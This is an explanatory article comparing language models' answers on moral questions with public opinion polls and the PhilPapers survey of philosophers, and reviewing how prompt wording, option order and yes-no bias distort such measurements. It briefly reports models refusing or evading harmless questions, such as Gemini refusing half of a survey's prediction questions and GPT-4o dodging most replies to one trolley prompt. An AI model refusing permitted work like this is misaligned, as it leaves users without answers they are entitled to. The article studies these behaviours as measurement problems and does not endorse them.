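# Comparing the Moral Positions of Language Models with Public Opinion and Professional Philosophers

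## The question and the human surveys behind it

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer moral questions. To compare models with people, researchers give a model questions that pollsters have asked the public, or that academic philosophers have answered in surveys of their profession, and measure whose answers the model's answers resemble. A model's moral stance here means the position it expresses when asked for its own view, whether or not it believes anything.

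American adults are more accepting of capital punishment than professional philosophers are. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that 52% of American adults called the death penalty morally acceptable in a May 2026 telephone poll. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 75% of those who answered called capital punishment impermissible and 18% called it permissible. A model that condemns the death penalty agrees with most philosophers and disagrees with about half of the American public. If a model replies "it depends," it gives an answer that fewer than one in ten people gave in either survey.

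A model's position on such questions matters because many people now consult a small number of models, and those models learned from text written in particular decades. A language model built in 1800 from the books and newspapers of the day would have learned from many texts that treated slavery as lawful and ordinary. If it reproduced the average opinion in them, it would have passed that opinion on to every user who asked. Something similar could happen now with a practice that few people question. A model that departs from public opinion also raises a concern, because its different views most likely come from the company that trained it and the writers whose text that company favoured, neither of which the model's users chose.

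Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text that includes web pages, books, forum arguments and computer code. Nobody tells it at this stage which moral opinions are correct. It learns how people with many different views write about abortion or eating meat, roughly in proportion to how much they write and how much of their writing the developers collected. Those proportions can be very different from the ones in an opinion poll. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer users well by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding answers that human raters or other models prefer, and often training it on written principles. Post-training affects whether the model takes a side when a user asks about the death penalty, and it may affect which side. The model's default answer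 is the one it gives when nobody has given it a character to play. Both stages shape that answer, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone which stage produced it.

### Four human reference points

"Human values" is too vague a standard for this kind of comparison, because how people act, how they answer surveys and what specialists think can all differ from one another. It helps to distinguish four reference points.

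Majority practice is what most people do. Most people eat meat, and someone who buys chicken every week counts as a meat eater even if they tell a pollster that factory farming is cruel. Public opinion is what a representative sample of a population says in a survey. Academic opinion is the distribution of views among professional philosophers, and in research on language models it nearly always means the PhilPapers results. Reformist opinion is the view that a widely accepted practice is seriously wrong and should end. The eighteenth-century campaigners against the slave trade held this kind of view, as do people today who want to close all animal farms.

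Academic and reformist opinion are easy to confuse because they coincide on some questions. Most philosophers reject capital punishment, as do the campaigners who want to abolish it, so a model's condemnation of it could reflect either group's opinion. Eating animals is a better question for distinguishing the two. In the PhilPapers Survey, 48% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that eating both animals and animal products is permissible in ordinary circumstances, while 18% took the vegan position that neither is. If a model called all use of animals for food a grave wrong, its answer would match reformist opinion but conflict with what most people do and with the view of the largest single group of philosophers.

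Reformists are by definition a minority, but they are included because some past moral minorities look right in retrospect. For long periods, most respectable people supported or were indifferent to slavery, judicial torture and the exclusion of women from voting, and only a few objected. It would be surprising if the present were the first period without a comparable error. A present-day moral blind spot is an accepted practice that later generations may judge a grave wrong. Factory farming is a frequent candidate, and others are very long prison sentences and the neglect of extreme poverty abroad.

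The historical argument gives a reason to think that some accepted practice is badly wrong, but it doesn't help identify which. Reformers have also made grave mistakes. Eugenics was a reform movement in the early twentieth century, with professors among its leaders, and later generations came to see it as an atrocity. A model therefore could not avoid the blind spots of its time simply by taking the reformist side of every question. Researchers can't score a model on whether it has avoided those blind spots, because nobody yet knows what they all are, but they can record whether it goes along with majority practice where reformists object, and how firmly.

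### The 2020 PhilPapers Survey

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers first ran the PhilPapers Survey in 2009, with 30 questions, and ran a larger version online in October and November 2020. They took the invitees from PhilPeople, a database of philosophers and their departments. In Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, they invited everyone in a permanent or tenure-track post at a philosophy department that grants bachelor's degrees and has at least four members. From other countries they invited only philosophers who had published in English and whose departments had at least four such people. They invited 7,685 people in total, 6,112 of them in the six English-speaking countries. They emailed each person and sent two reminders to those who had not responded. The survey was completed by 1,785 people, or 23%, and another 487 agreed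 to take part but did not finish.

Every respondent saw 40 main questions out of 100. The other 60, which include abortion and capital punishment, each went to a random sixth of respondents. People could then volunteer to answer more, and 925 went through the entire list. Because volunteers are not a random sample of the profession, the results on the 60 additional questions could lean towards the views of enthusiasts. The effect seems small for capital punishment, which 72.4% of everyone who saw the question called "impermissible", compared with 73.9% of those assigned it. Both totals include people who skipped the question. When Bourget and Chalmers also reweighted the assigned group's answers to match the profession's mix of genders and specialisms, the figure rose to 75.4%.

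The philosophers surveyed could accept a view or lean towards it, and the published percentages combine the two. They could also endorse several options, so the percentages for a question sometimes add up to more than 100. The remaining answers fall under "other", which covers respondents who wrote in an alternative view, were undecided, found the question too unclear to answer, or thought there was no fact of the matter. The 2009 PhilPapers survey offered similar "other" options.

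The handling of "other" answers affects any comparison with a model. On capital punishment, 843 philosophers chose "impermissible", 199 chose "permissible" and 80 gave some other answer, which yields the published 75% against it. If a researcher uses a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed options, the natural human counterpart leaves out the 80, and the share against capital punishment rises to 81%. The effect is much larger on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track where it will kill one. Among philosophers, 63% would divert it, 13% would not, and 23% gave another answer. Leaving out that last group raises support for diverting the trolley to about 83%, and a reader of the comparison may never notice the omission.

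Relatively few of the questions are moral. The full list, in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, includes time travel, vagueness, quantum mechanics and the interpretation of Plato. About 30 of the 100 belong to ethics, politics and other theories of value, and most of those concern theory, such as whether there are moral facts, whether "ought" implies "can", and what makes a life go well. Only six call for a moral verdict on something a person or a state might do. Four are about whether a practice is permissible (eating animals, abortion, capital punishment and human genetic engineering). The other two are about what one ought to do in the trolley problem and in the related footbridge case, where saving five people requires pushing a man to his death. A few more come close, such as the choice between capitalism and socialism, or whether to preserve, revise or eliminate racial categories. A model's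 overall agreement with philosophers across all 100 questions therefore mostly measures agreement about metaphysics, knowledge and language.

Most of the respondents are not ethicists. The most common specialisms, in order, were epistemology (the theory of knowledge), metaphysics, normative ethics and philosophy of mind. Among 643 respondents from leading departments who answered the question on eating animals, 131 listed normative ethics as a specialism and 64 listed applied ethics, and respondents could list both. Philosophers who publish on metaphysics and epistemology were also about one and a half times as common among the respondents as in the invited population. Answers can differ greatly by specialism. On the existence of God, 78% of philosophers of religion who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. Gaps on moral questions are far smaller: 41% of applied ethicists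 who chose one of the listed positions on eating animals accepted eating both meat and animal products, compared with 55% of other philosophers. These results don't show whether either group is a better moral guide than the public, and Bourget and Chalmers do not present them as a guide to the truth.

The respondents come from a narrow part of world philosophy. About four in five worked in the six English-speaking countries, and more than half of all respondents were in the United States. A Confucian ethicist who publishes only in Chinese, for example, could not have been included. Some 1,430 respondents identified with the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities, and only 113 with the continental tradition associated with France and Germany. Roughly three quarters were men. "Academic opinion" in the PhilPapers sense is therefore the opinion of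 mostly analytic, male and English-speaking philosophers in 2020. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept as reasonable the common objection that the questions were skewed towards certain traditions. They had looked for questions from other traditions but found few that enough of their invitees would recognise. They also agree that the listed answers were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and that some respondents overlooked the options for giving a different or combined answer.

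### How pollsters ask the public

Most of the material on public opinion comes from four sets of surveys, which differ in their respondents and in the kinds of answers they call for.

Of the human surveys, Gallup's Values and Beliefs poll comes closest to a list of moral verdicts. Each May since 2001, Gallup has telephoned a random sample of American adults and asked them to judge a series of behaviours, now 20. The 2026 round reached 1,001 people, with interviews in English or Spanish and at least 80% of them on mobile phones (Gallup, 2026). Interviewers read each item to about 750 respondents, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points. Gallup then weights the sample to match the adult population on age, education, race, region and several other characteristics, including party identification. The question begins "Regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal",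 and asks whether the respondent personally believes that the behaviour is, in general, "morally acceptable or morally wrong". Interviewers record "depends on the situation" or "not a moral issue" only if the respondent volunteers it. Few do, and on gay or lesbian relations in 2026 those two answers drew 1% each. Philosophers who were shown alternative answers on screen chose them far more often.

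The General Social Survey also covers adults in the United States. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972, mostly through interviews in people's homes, though many respondents in recent years have answered online. Its moral questions take several forms. On sexual conduct, respondents choose among four answers that run from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". On abortion, they say whether a woman should be able to obtain a legal abortion in each of several circumstances. On capital punishment, they favour or oppose the death penalty for murder. A researcher who gives a model all three kinds of question is therefore collecting judgements about wrongness, law and policy.

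For opinion outside the United States, the usual source is the World Values Survey. Since 1981, research teams in each participating country have interviewed national samples of adults in successive waves, mostly face to face. The 2017–2022 wave covered more than 60 countries. Respondents rate actions such as abortion, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia and the death penalty on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The scale records degrees of opinion that a choice between two answers would miss. Researchers who want to divide respondents into "for" and "against" have to choose the cutoff afterwards, because a respondent who picks 5 has neither approved nor condemned the action.

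The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington, now surveys Americans mainly through its American Trends Panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take regular surveys, mostly online. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports a survey of 3,554 adults, more than three times Gallup's sample. Pew's questions vary with the subject. On the death penalty, it offered four answers from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and in the same survey a choice between "morally justified" and "morally wrong". In a 2013 survey of 40 countries, it let people answer that something was morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or not a moral issue. Sizeable shares chose the last option, which suggests that Gallup gets almost no such answers in large part because of its question format.

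These surveys overlap very little with PhilPapers. Of Gallup's 20 behaviours, only abortion and the death penalty have a direct counterpart among the philosophers' questions. Gallup asks about wearing fur, testing medicines on animals and cloning them, but not about eating them. Even the abortion questions match only loosely. Philosophers judged first-trimester abortion with no special circumstances, while Gallup's respondents judged abortion in general and had to decide for themselves which cases to consider.

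### "Permissible", "acceptable" and "favor"

The death penalty is the only practice on which several recent surveys can be compared directly to see the effect of wording. In May 2026, Gallup asked about its morality, and 39% called it morally wrong (Bedard, 2026, *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable*). Later that year, Gallup asked whether people favour the death penalty for convicted murderers, and 49% did, the first figure below half since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). Between the two Gallup polls, Pew found clear majorities in support.

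| Survey | Method | Terms of the question | In support | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May 2026 | Telephone | Morally acceptable or morally wrong | 52% | 39% |
| Pew, July 2026 | Mostly online | Favor or oppose, for murder | 66% | 32% |
| Pew, July 2026 | Mostly online | Morally justified or morally wrong, for a crime like murder | 68% | 28% |
| Gallup, published November 2026 | Telephone | Favor or oppose, for murder | 49% | 45% |
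| PhilPapers, 2020 | Online | Permissible or impermissible | 18% | 75% |

Pew asked the same people both questions in the same week, and the answers differ by only two points. Gallup found a similarly small gap. Its *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* reports that in 2025, 56% called the death penalty morally acceptable and 53%, in separate polling, said they favoured it. Most Americans seem to treat approving of the death penalty and finding it moral as nearly the same thing.

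The interview method makes far more difference. Pew ran telephone and online surveys at almost the same time on three occasions in 2019 and 2020, while it was moving from phone to online. Support for the death penalty was 9 to 13 points higher online each time. In September 2019, 55% favoured it by phone and 65% online. Fewer people avoided the question online, and some may be less willing to tell a live interviewer that they support executions. Oliphant and Cerda warn that their online results are not directly comparable with telephone polls such as Gallup's, so the gap between 66% and 49% in the table is not evidence that support collapsed between July and November. A researcher can also make a model look closer to "the American public", or further from it, by choosing one reputable pollster over another.

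"Permissible" raises a different difficulty. For a philosopher, an act is permissible if it breaches no moral requirement. One can therefore think that execution is permissible in principle, because a murderer may deserve death, and still oppose the death penalty because courts convict innocent people. Respondents could also read the PhilPapers question as asking about capital punishment as states practise it, since the full wording is "Capital punishment: permissible or impermissible?", with no mention of a crime, a country or a standard of proof. Public opinion contains the same tension. In Pew's July survey, 73% thought there was some risk of executing an innocent person and 59% thought the death penalty does not deter serious crime, yet two thirds favoured it.

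Differences in wording could not plausibly explain the gap between the philosophers' 18% and any of the public figures, so philosophers and the public do disagree. Part of the disagreement is associated with education and politics. Oliphant and Cerda found that 52% of Americans with a postgraduate degree favoured the death penalty, compared with 71% of those with a high school education or less. Support was 36% among Democrats with a postgraduate degree and 38% among liberal Democrats. Nearly all philosophers hold postgraduate degrees, and they lean left, with 53% of PhilPapers respondents preferring socialism and 30% capitalism. They still oppose capital punishment more heavily than any of Pew's groups, though Pew's online format probably raises its figures for support somewhat. A model that opposes the death penalty may therefore resemble the philosophers because it resembles educated liberals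 in general, and we cannot tell from one question whether that is the reason.

Question order also adds noise, even in philosophers' answers. In the PhilPapers Survey, among philosophers who picked one of the two listed answers, 89% would divert the trolley if they saw the footbridge case first, and 78% if they saw it afterwards. In May 2004, when Gallup asked about same-sex marriage after other questions on gay and lesbian rights, 42% wanted the law to recognise same-sex marriages. In four other polls that year without those earlier questions, which Gallup records separately, the figure was between 32% and 36%. The wording varied slightly too, so order may not explain the whole gap.

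### Public opinion as a moving target

Over 25 years Americans have become more accepting of most of the behaviours on Gallup's list, but that trend has now stalled or reversed. Between May 2025 and May 2026, acceptance fell significantly for five of the 20 behaviours, by six to nine points each. Acceptance of birth control dropped from 90% to 83%, and of having a baby outside marriage from 67% to 58%. The other three were gambling, sex between teenagers and cloning animals.

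| Morally acceptable, % of US adults | First reading | Highest reading | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian relations | 40 (2001) | 71 (2022) | 64 | 62 |
| Death penalty | 63 (2001) | 71 (2006) | 56 | 52 |
| Gambling | 63 (2001) | 71 (2020 and 2022) | 63 | 57 |
| Sex between teenagers | 32 (2013) | 46 (2022) | 41 | 35 |
| Changing one's gender | 46 (2021) | 46 (2021) | 40 | 38 |

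With about 750 people answering each item, a change of a few points in one year may be chance. The four-point fall for the death penalty is not among the declines that Gallup counts as significant, but it continues a slide that began after 2006, and 52% is the lowest figure in the series. Events can also affect the results. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, points out that Gallup polled 1,200 adults for its later death penalty question after a failed execution in Tennessee. According to the same article, support in that much older series, which goes back to 1936, has ranged from 42% in 1966 to 80% in 1994. Anyone who predicted later generations' views from the direction of public opinion in 1966 would have been wrong for at least the next 28 years.

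A national figure can also stay almost the same while opinion shifts within groups. Acceptance of divorce went from 75% to 74% between 2025 and 2026, but it rose 12 points among Republicans and fell 14 among independents. Those swings are weaker evidence of real change than they seem, because the samples are only a few hundred people. On the death penalty, the parties are 43 points apart, so a model that gave the national average would match the views of neither party.

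These shifts affect how models score, because a model's training text and the poll it is compared with can have different dates. A model whose answers on gay and lesbian relations exactly matched American public opinion in 2022 would score perfectly against Gallup's figure for that year, 71%, but would look nine points too permissive against the 2026 figure. Philosophers' views have been steadier. Among those who answered the PhilPapers Survey in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions changed by less than two points. The 2009 survey did not ask about abortion or capital punishment, so its only figures on those two questions are from 2020 and are now six years old.

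## How a model is asked for its moral position

A researcher who wants to compare a model with the public on the death penalty could give the model three different tasks. She could ask whether the death penalty is permissible, ask what share of Americans find it acceptable, or tell the model to answer as a retired police officer in Ohio. The model might reply "no", "about half" and "yes" without contradicting itself.

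Only the plain question produces the model's default answer, which is the evidence for its moral stance. The question about Americans is a prediction task, so researchers can check the model's reply against a poll. When the model answers as the police officer, it is a simulated respondent, and its reply depends partly on the description of the officer. Researchers create many such respondents when they want to recover the spread of opinion among philosophers.

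Studies often blur the difference between asking a model for its own answer and asking it to predict a poll. A common method, which Santurkar and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the probability a model gives to each answer with the share of people who chose that answer. A 60% probability of "permissible" means that the same model would give different answers if asked repeatedly. A poll can produce the same percentage even if most people would give the same answer every time. The two figures can therefore match even if the model would predict the poll badly when asked to.

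The pseudonymous blogger dynomight tested prediction separately, by posing twelve moral puzzles and asking what percentage of "current Western adults" would agree with something in each. One puzzle was about requiring egg producers to detect male chicks before they hatch, at a cost of two cents an egg, and a much stranger one was about an AI persuading humanity to be eaten by a giant alien squid. The puzzles were answered by 1,547 readers and eight leading models. The models' estimates were close to the readers' average estimates, with more scatter on the strange puzzles. Google's Gemini refused half the questions.

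Readers also gave their own opinions, which dynomight kept separate from their predictions. About 12% favoured painlessly killing a dying grandmother so that her money could go to charity, and 11% opposed the egg rule. Readers with these views predicted that most people would disagree with them. Nobody polled Western adults on these puzzles, so the results show only that models' predictions are similar to those of dynomight's readers. A model may still predict the public's answer well and give a different one when asked for its own.

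### A forced-choice trial, step by step

Most studies that seek a default answer use a forced choice. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole procedure for one such survey, MoralChoice, which presented 1,367 short scenarios to 28 models. In one scenario, your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and she asks you to help her die. The options are to refuse or to assist.

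The researcher first writes a prompt with the scenario, the question "Which of the following would you do?", two options labelled A and B, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. Scherrer and colleagues also wrote a version in which the model must repeat its chosen option word for word, and another that asks a yes-or-no question about whether it would prefer one action over the other. They wrote each version with the actions in both orders, making six forms of every question, and gave the model each form in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

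A model replies by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it follows the model's probabilities unchanged. Researchers can draw many replies and count them, or they can read the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. Reading the probabilities takes less computation, but some companies do not reveal them, and they are of little use if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

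Scherrer and colleagues sampled replies at temperature 1, ten for each form of an ambiguous question and five for each form of a clear one. Each model therefore gave 60 replies to an ambiguous scenario across its six forms. If the model refuses to assist the mother in 45 of them, its response distribution (the share of replies choosing each option) is 75% to 25%. All 60 replies come from one model, unlike the answers of 60 people in a poll. More repetitions would give a more precise estimate of how the model answers that question, but wouldn't show how it would answer a different one.

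Software then sorts the replies into the listed options. For short answers, it only needs to check for an exact match, then for common variants such as "I would choose option A". A human reader or a second model has to decide which position a free-text reply takes.

Some replies fit none of the options. When models refused, Scherrer and colleagues added an instruction not to say that a language model cannot answer moral questions. They excluded any remaining invalid replies from the calculation, and if a model gave no valid reply to one form of a question, they recorded a probability of 0.5 for each action. A model that always refuses therefore gets the same score as one that is evenly split between the two actions. The forced choice also leaves no room for other answers, which 23% of philosophers gave to the trolley problem. When more options are added, how often a model chooses them depends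 on the instructions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) offered twelve models two ways out of each dilemma, a compromise and a reframing. All twelve chose one of these less often under a neutral prompt than when told to consider ethics, feasibility and the resolution of conflict.

### Wording that changes the question

Many models used to answer requests for their opinion by saying that, as an AI, they had none. Some researchers avoid this reply by asking hypothetically. The January 2025 LessWrong forum post *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey* asked five models how they would answer "if you had opinions". That wording implies that the model has no opinions, so the model may write what a person with philosophical opinions would typically say, which is closer to simulating a respondent than to giving a default answer.

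In that post, the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o was to push the man off the footbridge to save five people. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, asked GPT-4o about the same case 100 times in each of four other wordings, and none of the answers endorsed pushing him. The hypothetical phrase may not explain the difference, since the post reports a single answer and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. Still, anyone who read only the post would have been wrong about GPT-4o's answer to nearly every other wording.

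Himmelreich checked a 2025 claim by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, are more likely to endorse sacrificing one person to save five. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl named the trolley problem in their prompt without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" In one alternative prompt, Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible.

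| Model | Trolley, "Should I?" | Trolley, "permissible?" | Footbridge, "Should I?" | Footbridge, "permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% yes | 99% yes | 0% yes | 0% yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 97% | 5% | 9% |

GPT-4o said yes in 14% of its replies to that prompt, but in 69% it refused or gave no clear answer. The clear answers split about evenly between yes and no. A researcher who discarded the unclear replies would call GPT-4o undecided, and one who kept them in the total would call it opposed to diverting the trolley. With the other wording, both would conclude that it almost always favours diverting it. Himmelreich attributes the evasions to safety training triggered by a request for personal advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o said yes every time when he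 described the scenario in full and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

A unanimous result can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini answered yes to the trolley question even when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its 100% may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes. Its jump from 7% to 92% on the footbridge is easier to defend, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do, and a careful person might also answer the two questions differently. PhilPapers asked philosophers whether capital punishment is permissible but what one ought to do in the trolley case, so a researcher who swaps those terms is asking a different question from the one the philosophers answered.

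Even identical prompts can give different results. On 5 March 2026, 30% of GPT-4o's 1,000 replies to the original trolley prompt were yes. Nine days later, with the same model version and settings, the figure was 14%. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model.

### Certainty, consistency and option order

A model that splits its answers evenly may have no view, or it may be reacting to the layout of the question. To distinguish these cases, Scherrer and colleagues measured certainty and consistency. They measured certainty within each form of a question using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of replies on each option. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when a model always gives the same reply, about 0.7 when it splits 80 to 20 between two options, and 1 when it splits evenly. They measured consistency by how far the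 replies to each form differed from the average over all six. A model that always picks the option listed first and a model that picks at random both average 50–50 over the two orders, but the former is perfectly certain within each form and completely inconsistent across them.

In the clear scenarios, most of the 28 models chose the action that human annotators preferred, and in the ambiguous ones most were close to an even split. The exceptions included GPT-4, two early versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2, which were both certain and consistent on ambiguous questions and largely agreed with one another. All four refused to assist the mother's suicide at least 75% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer, 2024) explains the same survey for general readers on the website of the research organisation FAR.ai. Shi and Scherrer treat a model as having a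 fixed opinion only if it is both certain and consistent. If it is consistent but uncertain, they say it has no strong opinion, and if it is certain but inconsistent, it may be responding to something other than the meaning of the question. The 28 models are long out of date, but researchers still use the scenarios and the method.

A year later, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that option order could account for much of what earlier studies had taken for opinion. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau, and measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter. Every model was biased towards or away from the letter A, whatever it stood for. In their worked example, a model gives "A" a probability of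 about 0.8 whether A means "yes" or "no". Averaged over the two orders, the probability of "yes" is about 0.5.

After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over orders in this way, models without post-training spread their answers nearly evenly across the options on almost every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but only 6 of its 25 answers were closer to the American population's than to an even spread.

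A model whose answers are evenly spread will seem to resemble whichever group is most divided. If a model answered the death penalty question at random, half the time "acceptable" and half the time "wrong", it would be two points away from the 52% acceptance Gallup found among American adults and 32 points away from the philosophers' 18%. A careless researcher would conclude that the model shares the public's view, even though the model has no view. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real opinion surveys, including Pew's American Trends Panel and the World Values Survey. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that models without post-training best matched moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. These were the ideology, income and religion groups in those polls whose answers were closest to an even spread.

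The census questions cover topics such as sex, income and whether the respondent has recently given birth, for which a model has no true answer. A settled answer about the death penalty would be less surprising, and many models now have one. The critique is therefore strongest for older models and for studies that compare many groups on small differences in closeness.

### Forced answers and open answers

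*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond when they are not forced to choose an answer. It used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions on economic and social issues with no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose, five of the ten models never or almost never picked a listed answer, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that fitted no option, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were outright refusals. Some earlier researchers had added pressure to their prompts to get usable answers. Röttger and colleagues also tried this, warning that the user would otherwise lose their job. Some models then complied more often, while others stopped answering.

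They then asked GPT-3.5 and a small model from the French company Mistral to write free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5's majority answer changed from agreement in multiple choice to disagreement in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and the Mistral model's did so on 23. Neither model's majority answer ever changed in the opposite direction. This pattern suggests a habit of agreeing with listed statements, or of disagreeing in free text, at least as much as a change of political view. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" on the statement, but disagreed when asked for its "view".

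The reasons for keeping forced choice are mostly practical. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers millions of replies and argues that longer free-text answers would take too much computing at that scale.

### Whether newer models are steadier

Recent models are steadier than those of 2023 in some ways, though the studies use different tests and rarely the same models. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They altered the stories without changing the conflict and asked four models from 2024 and 2025 who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of verdicts, barely more than changed when the models were asked the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view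 changed 24.3%. The format of the task had an even larger effect. Verdicts from two structured formats, which differed in details such as whether the verdict or the explanation came first, matched only 67.6% of the time.

Irrelevant material before the question can also affect the answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short texts and images that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. They placed these before questions from MoralChoice and two other collections. Unpleasant texts generally made models less likely to choose the action that follows a moral rule. The largest drop, averaging more than 30 percentage points in clear scenarios, was in a small Llama model with three billion parameters. Much of that drop seems to come from having any extra text at all, since the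 model chose the rule-following action only a little over 10 points less often after unpleasant texts than after neutral ones. For GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model in the study, many of the effects were not statistically significant. Letting a model reason before answering weakened the effect but did not remove it.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on recent models. A model that answers "yes" to "do you approve?" endorses an action, but it also produces a particular word and often picks the option printed first. To separate these three things, Huang gave ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models 20 moral dilemmas in versions that varied one feature at a time, and collected 1.35 million replies.

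Suppose a model is asked about sacrificing one person to save many, once as "do you approve?" and once as "do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that it endorses the sacrifice by answering "yes" to the first question, and p₋ the probability that it does so by answering "no" to the second. The model's stance is z = p₊ + p₋ − 1, and its bias toward "yes" is b = p₊ − p₋. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the stance is +0.2, which is mildly in favour, and the bias is +0.6. A researcher who asked only the first question would report 90% support, while one who asked only the second would report 30%.

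Huang found at least one bias of this general kind in all 23 tested combinations of model and reasoning setting. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to +1, nearly all of it from avoiding the word "yes" and the option printed first. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased when Huang compared "approve" with "oppose", but with neutral labels such as A and B it showed a bias of +0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the proposition. Reasoning reduced the largest biases, and Claude Opus 5 had only small ones at its maximum reasoning setting.

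The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model had little preference between the options, and almost vanished where its preference was strong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that verdicts changed most in ambiguous cases. Models will therefore look steadier in studies that use clear-cut questions than in studies that use contested ones, but the contested questions matter most for a comparison with divided human opinion.

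Other recent results are mixed. *ABHBench* (2026) found no significant effect of option order for most models, although o3 and o3-mini showed one in about 9% of scenarios. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asked five models to rank moral principles by how wrong it is to violate them. Even the most consistent model, GPT-5.2, gave the same ranking in both orders for only three of six sets of scenarios. Ranking several principles is harder than choosing one action, which may explain part of the difference. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), which covers 366,120 forced choices by eight models, reports identical answers to all five versions of a question in 57% to 69% of cases. It also reports that at least three versions agreed in every case, but this is guaranteed when a question with two options is answered five times.

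Consistent answers also don't guarantee a considered view. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral argument and cut the share of verdicts that changed with option order from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when each party in turn described the same conflict, the trained model's verdicts still favored whichever party was describing it in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training.

Free text now looks like a workable alternative for questions with two sides. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words, 97.5% of replies committed to a course of action, and two judge models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The stances had a typical correlation of 0.87 with the same models' ratings on numerical scales. Finer categories are harder to apply consistently. Two people who sorted free-text verdicts for Van Nuenen and Sachdeva agreed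 on 66% of cases when they used five categories of blame, and on 89% when they only decided whether the narrator was at fault.

### Minimum checks for a credible study

Himmelreich and Röttger and colleagues both make recommendations for future studies. Together with the results on option order and yes-no bias, they suggest a minimum for any study that compares a model's moral stance with human opinion:

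- State which task the model received, and publish the exact prompts.
- Choose the prompts and the analysis in advance, since anyone who tries ten wordings can report the most convenient one.
- Ask each question in several wordings and in every option order, with neutral labels as well as "yes" and "no". A hundred replies per version keep the margin of error within about ten points, at little cost.
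- Put some of the questions in free text, allow a category for replies that take no clear position, and have people check a sample of the coding.
- Report refusals and unclear replies separately, and treat "other" answers from people in a comparable way.
- Repeat the test on another day, and record the model version, the date and the reasoning setting.
- Work out how close random answers would come to each human group, and claim a resemblance only where the model comes clearly closer.
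- Limit the conclusion to the kind of question tested. A model's multiple-choice answers about the death penalty may not match what it would write in an essay on the subject.

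## How the distance between a model and a population is calculated

Once researchers have replies they trust, they still have to turn two lists of percentages into a statement about how close a model is to a group of people. Several measures do this, and they can disagree about the same data. The PhilPapers question on eating animals serves as the worked example here. It offers omnivorism, vegetarianism (only eating animal products is permissible) and veganism. Qualia Garden, a website that compares models' answers with human survey results, reports this split:

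| | Omnivorism | Vegetarianism | Veganism | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 models | 44% | 5% | 13% | 38% |
| Philosophers | 47% | 26% | 18% | 10% |

The site gives the match an "alignment" score of 71 out of 100.

### Agreement with the majority option

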